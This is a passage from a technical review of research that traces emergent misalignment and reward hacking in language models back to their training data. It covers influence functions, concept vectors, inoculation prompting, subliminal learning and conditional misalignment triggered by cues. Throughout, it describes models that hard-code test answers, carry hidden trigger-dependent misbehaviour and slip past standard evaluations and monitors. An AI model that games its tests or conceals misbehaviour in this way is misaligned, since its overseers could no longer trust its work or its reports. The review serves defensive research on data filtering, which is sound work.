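Removing a fifth from either end tests only the extremes of the ranking. To test the middle too, Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by influence, cut it into ten parts of 590 examples each and trained separate models on each part. Compared with models trained on a random tenth, misalignment was 20 percentage points lower in models trained on the least influential part and 20 points higher in those trained on the most influential part. The parts in between mostly followed the predicted order. Misalignment also changed gradually across WildGuard's ranking, but usually less steeply.

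Training on a random 5% of the dataset, or 295 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% the researchers chose. Training on 1% had little effect, but it took only four steps, all while the learning rate was still rising from zero. When the researchers repeated the 59 most influential examples for as many steps as a full run, most of the misalignment came back. Repeating the 59 least influential examples barely raised the misalignment rate.

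These results explain why removal had only a modest effect. If a few hundred examples are enough to cause broad misalignment, a filter that removes the worst fifth leaves more than enough bad advice in the data.

(The reference gradient came from answers to the same questions that measured misalignment, so the filter could have been tailored to the test. Paulo and colleagues checked this by building it from only half of the questions and found the same pattern on the full set. References built from one kind of question, such as personal advice, also worked reasonably well for the others.)

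### Perfect labels, no better filter

The two tests most clearly gave different results on a dataset of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the halves almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while EK-FAC reached 0.9171. But when Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of the examples that each method scored highest and retrained, filtering with EK-FAC left slightly less misalignment. They describe the two filters as equally good in one place and EK-FAC as better in another, so the safest reading is that WildGuard's higher AUC did not make it a better filter.

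The composition of the data makes this more surprising. Everything WildGuard removed was bad advice, compared with 96% of what EK-FAC removed, so bad advice made up 37.5% of the data WildGuard left and 38.5% of the data EK-FAC left. The models trained on EK-FAC's data were still no more misaligned than those trained on WildGuard's, presumably because EK-FAC had removed more of the damaging bad examples. AUC doesn't measure how a filter ranks the bad examples against each other, which matters when the filter can remove only some of them.

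The result also depends on how much data the developer removes. If they removed half, WildGuard would take out nearly all the bad advice, while EK-FAC would miss about one bad example in six, assuming its scores for good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width. (The same assumption predicts that about 97% of EK-FAC's top fifth would be bad, close to the 96% that Paulo and colleagues found.) A handful of missed examples can do harm, so the text classifier would probably be the better choice. Influence scores are more useful when discarding everything suspicious would remove too much data, or when every example looks equally suspicious.

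### How well the ranking carries over to other models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the cosine experiment with ten Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In every model, removing the most influential fifth of the training examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. The gap was sometimes smaller than in OLMo, but for most models it was larger than the gap from WildGuard's scores.

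The examples ranked as most influential differed between models. For the car advice, rank correlations between different models' scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training accounts for only part of the difference.

Scores from another model still helped, but usually less than the target model's own. Being in the same family did not reliably predict how well scores transferred. Within Qwen 2.5, scores from the 14-billion-weight model recovered only about half of the gap that the 7-billion-weight model achieved with its own scores. This is a reason for caution about computing gradients with a small model to save compute. SafeTulu did this successfully, but it was looking for data similar to openly unsafe answers, and the bad advice here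 is subtler.

### From a gradient to an activation projection

Reference answers contain incidental detail as well as the behaviour an investigator cares about. In one example from Kowal and colleagues, a misaligned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon and added remarks about identity checks and freedom of speech. An ordinary influence function traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence, the alternative that Kowal and colleagues propose, traced it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

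It replaces the loss on the reference answer with a direction $v$ in the model's activations. For a trait such as "evil", $v$ can be a persona vector, which separates the activations of responses that show the trait from those of responses that don't. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at one layer for an input $x$. The strength of the concept is $f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$, and the influence of a training example $z$ on it is

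$$I_v(z)=-\,\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

A positive value means that more of $z$ in training would strengthen the concept. (Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would reverse the ranking.)

Computing this still takes gradients and an inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues reduce it to a much cheaper score in several steps:

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product of two gradients.
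2. Use the chain rule to send both gradients through the activations at the layer where $v$ lives. If $J_x$ and $J_z$ are the tables of how each activation changes with each weight, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to the activations, the score becomes $-v^{\top}J_xJ_z^{\top}g$.
3. Replace $J_xJ_z^{\top}$ with the identity as well. This leaves $-v\cdot g$, and the input $x$ drops out.
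4. Approximate $-g$ by the difference between the activations of the training response $y$ and those of the model's own response $\hat y$ to the same prompt. The score is now $v\cdot\big(a(y)-a(\hat y)\big)$, known as projection difference. DataShield's score has the same form.
5. Leave out $a(\hat y)$, so that the model doesn't have to write its own responses. The result, $v\cdot a(y)$, is called the vector filter.

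The last step can change the ranking. Suppose one training response has a projection of 2.0 on the evil direction and the model's own response has 1.8, while for a second example the projections are 1.5 and 0.3. The vector filter ranks the first example higher. Projection difference subtracts the model's own projection, which leaves 0.2 and 1.2, so it ranks the second higher. This makes more sense because the first example would teach the model little that it doesn't already do.

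Step 3 is the most drastic. The product $J_xJ_z^{\top}$ describes how training on $z$ can affect $x$ through the weights that both depend on, which is the information a gradient adds to activations. The derivation explains why the methods are related but gives no reason to expect the same ranking, and in practice the rankings differ a good deal. Scores from methods that use the vector $v$ tended to agree, but the correlation between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions was only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets.

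### Retraining with Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. The datasets covered extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and grade-school maths with mistakes. A judge then rated the models for evil and for sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user too readily. Removing data by Concept Influence changed Qwen's evil ratings most on all four datasets, and ordinary influence functions also worked.

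The scores that need less compute worked better when the training data were closer to the trait. They did well on opinions and medical advice, where the misaligned responses are openly hostile or dangerous. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than the gradient methods. This makes sense because the model does not represent a wrong sum as evil, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model worse.

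Gradient-based methods did not always perform best. For sycophancy, projection difference was the best method in Qwen on opinions and medical advice, and the vector filter did well in Llama. Ordinary influence functions did worse than the vector-based methods on both traits in Llama.

Training on the top 10 to 20% of examples could produce a far more evil model than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the evil rating rose from about 1 to about 10 out of 100. This result should be discounted somewhat because half of the whole dataset is benign, while a good detector's top fifth contains almost no benign examples. A random sample of misaligned examples would be a fairer comparison. Paulo and colleagues' datasets avoid the problem because they contain only bad advice.

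Kowal and colleagues also tested ordinary data from OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B, a model not yet trained as an assistant, on the English part raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning it on just the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same score of 67 and an evil rating of 0.8. The vector filter needs the least compute of the methods and gave the best result here, but the evil ratings differ by just 1.5 points on a scale of 100, and a text filter might have removed the toxic conversations too.

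### When gradients are worth their cost

On 1,000 training examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference 142 seconds, ordinary influence functions 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence 1,170 seconds. The vector filter was therefore roughly 20 times faster than the last two, which are gradient methods. Their times leave out the inverse Hessian. At these speeds, scoring a dataset as large as Tulu 3 would take about 15 hours with the vector filter and nearly 13 days with Concept Influence.

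The gap is due more to these implementations than to gradients in general. Even with the backward pass, an efficient gradient method should take only about three times as long as a method that just reads activations. Kowal and colleagues processed one example at a time. SimpleLoRIF, with its much smaller model, would need about half a minute on one GPU.

Curvature looks like a poor use of extra computation for ranking examples. Paulo and colleagues found that EK-FAC was only slightly better than the cosine, and they switched to the cosine for their comparison of models because it was much faster. For a developer who must choose a method, the experiments favour different tools in different situations:

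| Situation | Method to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The bad examples are recognisable, and the developer can discard them all | Text classifier | WildGuard's AUC of 0.9998 on mixed advice |
| The training data resemble the unwanted behaviour | Vector filter or projection difference | Opinions, medical advice and OASST1 |
| The training data look unrelated to the unwanted behaviour | Gradients | Maths mistakes |
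| All the data are suspect, and only some can go | Gradients from the same model | Retraining on bad career advice |

Gradient methods also require work that the timings don't include. Both teams took their reference answers from a model that the data had already made misaligned, so a developer has to fine-tune once, notice the misbehaviour and collect examples of it before the search can begin. The vector methods can run on the original model and give a warning before fine-tuning.

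### How far to trust influence functions

Influence functions predict how a model would change if a given training example were removed, but in deep networks these predictions are often wrong. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested them on small networks that classify iris flowers, where they could compute the exact Hessian. They ranked examples by predicted influence and compared this with the ranking from retraining. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The predictions should be even less accurate for language models, which are much larger.

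The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. Language models violate this assumption, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the Hessian may then have no usable inverse. Practitioners therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction (damping).

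Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the altered formula estimates. They traced its disagreement with retraining to five sources, three of which account for most of it: retraining starts from fresh weights instead of the trained ones, damping keeps the weights close to where they were, and retraining may continue after the point where the original run stopped. The other two, errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations, were at least ten times smaller in most networks.

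What the formula does predict fairly well is the result of a different procedure, the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the weights when training stopped. The procedure looks for the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the model's prediction on training example $i$ has moved. The middle term pushes the model to do worse on $z$. The other two hold its remaining predictions and its weights in place. In effect, it asks how the finished model would change if it unlearned one example and otherwise stayed as it was.

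*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled the influence calculation to models with up to 52 billion weights and found its estimates competitive with those from iterative methods that need much more computation. This supports the calculation, but it does not establish that a developer who removed the top-ranked data and retrained would change the model as hoped.

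In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a largely negative answer. They mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mixture and traced its harmful answers back to the data. Three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first in 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of cases, while comparing the model's internal representations did so in 97.7%. When they planted backdoors with five different triggers, the gradient methods found an example with the right trigger 26 to 43% of the time, and comparing representations always found one.

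Random guessing would have found a harmful example 8% of the time, so two of the methods did far worse than chance. Like the AUC of 0.247, this suggests a systematic bias. One possibility is a bias toward examples with large gradient norms, which Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalized influence and the cosine similarity used by Paulo and colleagues both correct.

Li and colleagues offer other explanations. They argue that a language model's Hessian is nearly zero in most directions, so its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity. In their experiments, methods with and without the Hessian behaved alike. But the argument is incomplete, because the gradients of the training examples lie largely in the few directions where the curvature isn't zero. They also found that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful data broke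 the model's safety. They conclude that weight changes are a poor guide to behaviour. The result shows that distance alone is a poor guide, but an influence score also depends on the direction of the change.

Their main tests also assume that the most influential examples are the ones in the same category as the output, such as harmful data for a harmful answer. This measures how well a method separates categories, which favours methods that recognise a topic, and the WildGuard result shows that near-perfect labels don't guarantee a better filter. But their criticism of gradients also draws on one set of experiments in which they retrained models on the examples each method selected. Selection by internal representations produced better models than selection by gradients on two of the three tasks (classifying emotions and transforming sentences).

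Paulo and colleagues' retraining experiments partly answer these doubts. They trained fresh adapters on a reduced dataset, and the models changed in the direction the scores predicted, across three datasets and several model families. The scores therefore carry some information about the effects of actual retraining, even if the theory justifies them only as estimates of a different quantity. Removing hundreds of examples at once and averaging over 12 runs also avoids a problem that Basu and colleagues met on a large image dataset, where removing a single image had so little effect that even retraining gave unreliable results.

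The same design leaves the scores of individual examples unverified. An investigator can reasonably expect the top tenth of a ranking to do more damage than the bottom tenth, but nobody has shown that the first-ranked example matters more than the fiftieth. Two runs of the same model correlate at only 0.75 to 0.85, which suggests that such small differences in rank mean little.

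## Is hacking a property of the data or of the learning dynamics?

Paulo and colleagues found that the same piece of bad advice can rank among the most damaging examples for one model and much lower for another. This raises the question of whether an example is bad in itself. The three possible answers make different predictions.

The text view holds that hacking is a property of the example itself. Any competent reader or model should then recognise it, and an example that is bad for one model should be bad for every model.

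On the pairing view, hacking depends on both the example and the model. The same response may be a shortcut for a weak model but a legitimate solution for a strong one, so an example's score should change with the model and the checkpoint.

On the training view, the outcome depends on how training proceeds. The same examples, given to the same model, should lead to different behaviour if the prompts, the order of the examples or the update rule changes.

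All three views can be partly true. For gradient methods, the pairing view is partly true by definition, because a gradient is computed from both an example and a set of weights. Experiments can measure how much the scores change and whether a reader of the text could have predicted the outcome. The result also depends on whether the example includes the prompt or only the response. Changing the prompt creates a new example only if the prompt is included, and in that case a reader should see both the prompt and the response.

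### The same insecure code with a different request

Betley and colleagues' original study of emergent misalignment included a control dataset in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. The responses were identical to those in the dataset that did cause broad misalignment, so a reader who saw only the code could not have predicted which dataset would cause it.

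Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this difference in the gradients of 400 examples with each kind of request. He computed them in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, for one matrix of about 26 million weights in the last attention layer. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while gradients from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposite. Giordani concludes that the model responds to the intent behind a request and that the two datasets may push it in opposing directions.

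The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the comparison uses mean-centred gradients. Subtracting the overall mean from two equally large groups always leaves group averages that are exact opposites, however small the original difference was. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so training on either would move the weights in almost the same direction. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The uncentred cosines would show whether the two datasets conflict.

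The gradients contain information about the request, but this could come from its wording rather than its intent. Giordani describes the two kinds of prompt as comparable in length, yet in one printed pair the ordinary request has 19 words and the educational one has 52, including a fixed note about legitimate purposes. Giordani acknowledges in an appendix that structural differences between the datasets could explain the result. A useful control would add the same note to requests for secure code and check whether the gradients separate just as clearly.

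The behavioural difference is also less clear-cut than it first seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they wrapped those questions in text about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper. GPT-4o trained on the educational data gave 0.3% misaligned answers, so the effect also depends on the model.

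### Asking for the hack during training

A developer can use the request to control what a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B on Python problems whose solutions were all hacks that hard-coded the value needed to pass the test case shown in the prompt. In some runs, they added an instruction to write code that works only on that test case. They then tested the models without the instruction.

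The models trained with the instruction hacked less and solved more problems correctly than the model trained without it. Those trained with two of the four instructions also did better than the original model, although every solution they trained on was a hack. Wichers and colleagues think the model could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these solutions. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write C#, worked much worse, so a mismatch between training and test prompts doesn't explain the result.

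One possible reason this works is that a token the model already expects contributes little to the gradient. If the first token of a hard-coded answer has a probability of 0.05 after an ordinary prompt and 0.8 after a prompt that asks for hard-coding, its error signal falls from 0.95 to 0.2. If this explanation is right, instructions that produce more of the bad behaviour before training should prevent more of it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects in four cases. But none of their instructions made the Qwen model hack before training, and they still worked. In that case the model may have learned during training to associate hard-coding with the instruction.

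The text view fits these results if the reader also sees the prompt, since a model that hard-codes an answer on request is doing what the user asked. The text view has more trouble explaining why the exact wording of an instruction matters. In a maths task where the training data taught a model to agree with the user, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced the unwanted agreement. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective, which a reader would be unlikely to predict from the meaning of the two versions.

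Tan and colleagues tried the same idea on insecure code in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). According to Dubiński and colleagues, training with a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but system prompts related to insecure code could still elicit the misalignment.

### Honest answers that teach hacking

Training only on honest answers can also make a model hack more. In the LessWrong post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one. The model wrote such a special case in 28% of its responses.

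The researchers kept only honest solutions, 146 in all. A language model did most of the filtering, and a manual check caught two or three hacks it had missed. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the system prompt removed. The model hacked significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the system prompt during training, hacking decreased.

A standard identity helps to explain the difference. If a model samples responses to a prompt $x$ and trains on all of them with the same prompt, the average gradient is zero:

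$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

With the system prompt, the filter is therefore the only source of a consistent push, and it favours honest answers. Removing the prompt breaks the identity, so training also pushes the model towards all the changes the system prompt made to its responses, including its reasoning. In the filtered data, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned test cases and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests.

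Together with inoculation prompting, this gives four combinations:

| Responses in the training data | Prompt during training | Hacking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | Ordinary | Rises |
| Hard-coded | Asks for hard-coding | Much less than with the ordinary prompt, in the best cases |
| Honest, written under a prompt that encourages hacking | The same prompt | Falls |
| Honest, written under a prompt that encourages hacking | Ordinary | Rises |

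A filter that judges only final answers would pass every example in the last row. A monitor that reads the reasoning would do better, although in a random sample of ten responses, the researchers considered only two clearly suspicious and one borderline. They didn't train on the answers without the reasoning, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible for the result.

The effect also depended on the model. The same 146 responses increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. For a model that already hacks, the responses' honest endings may matter more than their occasional talk about tests. In every model, though, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

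The experiment covers one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. Ordinary RLVR uses the same prompt for sampling and training. The mismatch would arise if a developer generated data under one prompt and trained on it under another.

### Number sequences that transmit a preference

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from training text that contains no visible trace of it, which is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a teacher model that is prompted to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A student model trained on these numbers sometimes names cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also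 showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model.

Cloud and colleagues also have a theorem about a single gradient step, for a teacher and a student that start from the same weights $\theta$. The core of the argument is short. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$ and given it the trait. On an unrelated input $x$, its output changes by about $J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ is the table of how each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small step to imitate that output under a squared-error loss, its weights move by

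$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J_x^{\top}J_x\,\Delta.$$

The dot product with the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If $\Delta$ was a small step that lowered the loss on the trait, the student's loss on the trait either falls or stays the same.

In a simple model with two weights, the second weight controls the preference for cats, and the number the model writes is the first weight plus half the second. If the teacher's second weight rises by 0.2, its number rises by 0.1. When a student with the same starting weights trains on that number, the gap of 0.1 raises its two weights by 0.1 and 0.05 when $\eta=1$, so it picks up some of the preference. If the student's number were the first weight minus half the second, training on the same number with the same gap would lower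 the second weight by 0.05 and weaken the preference.

The argument covers only one small step and a teacher with changed weights, whereas in the cat experiment a prompt gives the teacher its preference. The student in that experiment also trains on sampled numbers, not on the teacher's full output. The effect is still the best evidence against a pure text view, because a reader would find no sign of the preference in the numbers. Gradients could in principle help here, since the numbers' gradients should point slightly towards answers about cats.

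The title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA adapters. If this is right, the same numbers would transmit the preference under one update rule but not another, as the training view predicts.

(The researchers behind the LessWrong experiment considered subliminal learning as an explanation for their result. They expected a subliminal effect not to carry over to a different base model, yet their data raised hacking relative to ordinary training in every model. So subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.)

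### Misbehaviour that appears only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that after several popular remedies for emergent misalignment, models still give misaligned answers when the prompt contains a certain cue. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions. When they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

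They also diluted insecure code with helpful conversations, either by mixing the two or by training on the code first and the conversations afterwards. The cue was a system prompt that asks for the answer as a Python string. These are the rates of misaligned answers from GPT-4o:

| Training data | Ordinary questions | With the coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | at most 0.4% | 22.3% |
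| Mixed, 90% insecure code | at most 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 helpful conversations | about 0.1% | 0.41% |

The table allows a rough test of whether order matters. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, so it makes up about 38% of the training data in the last row. Since the overall rate rises steadily with the share of insecure code, a mixed dataset with the same share should give a rate between 22% and 25%. Training on the code first gave a rate about 50 times lower. This is not a controlled comparison, because the runs may have differed in other ways, such as the total number of examples.

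Random variation between training runs also matters. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a dataset that gives the model Hitler's personality when a question has a certain format, using an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters when role-playing. The prompt suppressed the persona in nine of the ten copies when they were tested without a system prompt. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of these copies never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. The copies differed only in their random seed, so no score computed from the examples before training could have predicted which ones would do this.

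Inoculation also made it hard to guess which cues would bring out the persona. Even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the training prompt, could bring it out. The training prompt itself brought out the persona almost every time in inoculated models, compared with 31% of the time in models trained without inoculation.

The match between data and model also mattered. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write false answers to trivia questions, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set with an inoculation prompt. When tested with that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% of the time after training on Qwen's. In further experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment was higher when the training responses had higher loss, meaning that the model assigned them lower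 probability. Training each model on its own responses substantially reduced conditional misalignment in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

These results suggest that gradient filters could miss examples that teach the model to misbehave only in certain contexts, such as coding. A reference set built from answers to ordinary questions represents misbehaviour that appears without a cue, so these examples might get a low score. The usual test after filtering could miss the problem too, because a filter that removes most of the bad examples leaves a few among many good ones, and Dubiński and colleagues produced conditional misalignment with this kind of mixture. Developers could add cues from the suspect data to the questions, both when they build the reference set and when they test the retrained model, but they would need some idea of what the suspect data are.

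### Predicting hacks from early checkpoints

If hacking develops during training, it might be possible to predict it. In a blog post, EleutherAI describes trying to predict which types of exploit a model will learn. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, on coding problems with planted loopholes, saving checkpoints during training. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, partly because it allowed more experiments.

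Early in training, hacks are so rare that counting them directly would take too many samples. The researchers trained a second copy of the model, the donor, on finished exploits without any reasoning, and let it write its own reasoning. They gave the opening words of this reasoning to the model under study and counted how often it went on to hack. They then used importance sampling, weighting each hack by the model's probability of writing that opening divided by the donor's. If the donor writes an opening with a probability of 0.1 and the model with a probability of 0.0001, a hack that follows it counts as 0.001.

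At the first checkpoint, the model hacked in about 3 of every 10,000 attempts, and the estimated hacking rate was 100,000 times too low. But the trend in the estimates predicted which exploit types would later exceed a rate of 10%, with an AUC of 0.90 after two checkpoints and 1.00 after three. The trend in the probability of finished exploits, without any reasoning, did no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.45.

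The researchers call the prediction task too easy. It had only 16 cases, and most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mainly had to recognise which model was learning to hack. The post is also inconsistent about whether the main model trained on the same exploits the researchers used for testing. The method doesn't use gradients, and it predicts types of exploit, not individual problems.

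The hacks also changed during training. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 observed exploits came with reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, this share had fallen to 16.7% of 192 exploits. The researchers describe the early exploits as looking accidental and the later ones as looking deliberate. An automatic check would reward both kinds equally. Responses with the same final code can therefore come from different processes at different checkpoints, and the early, accidental exploits may teach a model to hack deliberately later.

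### How much the text still predicts

The text view remains a good approximation for whole categories of data. Paulo and colleagues trained models from three families on the same bad advice, and all of them became misaligned. Earlier work they cite found that harmless versions of such datasets do not have a comparable effect. WildGuard separates good and bad advice almost perfectly, which also fits this view.

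Some of the finer ranking also carries over between models, as it did with SafeTulu. For the car advice, the rank correlations between different models' influence scores are mostly 0.3 to 0.6. These figures understate the similarity, because even two runs of the same model correlate at only about 0.8. A standard correction divides by this limit, which raises the cross-model correlations to roughly 0.4 to 0.75. The shared part of the ranking is therefore substantial, and it must come from the examples or from something the models have in common, such as similar pretraining data.

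Mistral's gradient signal for insecure code appeared only after fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence for the pairing view than it seems, because the signal may come partly from programs the model had already been trained on.

The evidence suggests that text is usually enough to recognise a bad kind of data, at least when the prompt and reasoning are visible. Which examples of that kind do the most damage depends considerably on the model. The prompts, the order of the data and chance can affect how the damage shows up and whether it appears in an ordinary test. The evidence for this last point comes mostly from emergent misalignment. For reward hacking, the clearest support is that changes to the update rule, such as Deng and colleagues' trusted-direction projection, delayed or prevented hacking even though the loophole remained.

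### What one gradient can decide

A gradient fingerprint describes one small training step from one set of weights. It can help predict whether training on a particular response to a prompt at that point would make certain other responses more likely, but it can't determine what the model will do at the end of a long run.

The order of the data shows what is missing. Suppose a model takes one step on example $a$ and one on example $b$. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be their gradients at the starting weights, and $H_a$ and $H_b$ the tables of second derivatives of their losses. If the model trains on $a$ first, the step changes the gradient of $b$ by about $-\eta H_b g_a$. The final weights for the two orders therefore differ by

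$$\theta_{a,b}-\theta_{b,a}\approx\eta^2\,(H_b\,g_a-H_a\,g_b).$$

The fingerprints at the start are the same in both cases. For a single pair the difference is tiny, since $\eta=0.0001$ gives $\eta^2=10^{-8}$. But a run of 10,000 steps contains about 50 million pairs of steps. If gradients and curvatures are around 1 and the effects all add up, the pairs contribute about 0.5 in total, compared with 1 for the steps themselves. In practice many of these effects cancel, but there is no general reason to ignore them over a long run.

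Recomputing fingerprints at later checkpoints, as TracInCP does when it adds up scores over a run, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the checkpoints all come from one run. If the developer drops the flagged examples and retrains, the new run passes through different weights.

The prompt used to compute a fingerprint matters for the same reason. If a model wrote a response under one prompt and will train on it under another, the fingerprint should be computed with the training prompt. In the LessWrong experiment, a fingerprint computed with the original system prompt would have corresponded to a training run in which hacking fell.

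### Produced by hacking or teaching it

Much of the disagreement between the three views comes from conflating two questions: whether the model relied on a hack when it wrote a response, and whether training on that response will teach hacking. The answers can differ. Training on hacks in the inoculation experiments taught much less hacking than usual, while training on honest answers in the LessWrong experiment taught more of it.

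A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* argued that training on a rewarded answer may not strengthen the computation that produced it, because the gradient points towards the easiest way to make the same tokens more likely, which could be a different computation.

For example, in the two-path model from the first section with $a=(1,1)$ and $w=(2,\,0.1)$, the model answers mainly through the task path, so its response is honest. One training step on this response lowers the loss by 0.013 per unit of $\eta$ on a task-only input and by 0.052 on a hint-only input. The honest response improves the model's use of the hint four times as much because the model has more room to improve on that path. With $w=(0.1,\,2)$, the response is a hack and the two figures swap, so training on it mostly teaches the task.

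The detection methods in the earlier sections measure different sides of this distinction:

| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Hint swapping | Whether the model's success on a problem depends on the hint |
| TRACE | Whether the model could have given the rewarded answer early |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | Whether the response looks like a hack |
| Activation probe | Whether the model's internal state resembles that of a model trained to hack |
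| Influence scores | Roughly what training on the example would teach, at the weights used |
| Removing examples and retraining | What a group of examples taught under those training conditions |

Even hint swapping doesn't directly show how a model produced a particular response. A model that fails with a wrong hint may still have written the original response honestly, for instance because it solves the problem only some of the time.

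GRIFT falls between the two claims. Its score comes from gradients, so mathematically it is closer to measuring what a response teaches the model. But it was evaluated mainly against labels from hint swapping and GPT-5's judgments, which concern how a response came about or whether its reasoning holds up. Those labels suit someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but GRIFT's fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to cleaning training data, because it measured how the model behaved after training on the selected responses.
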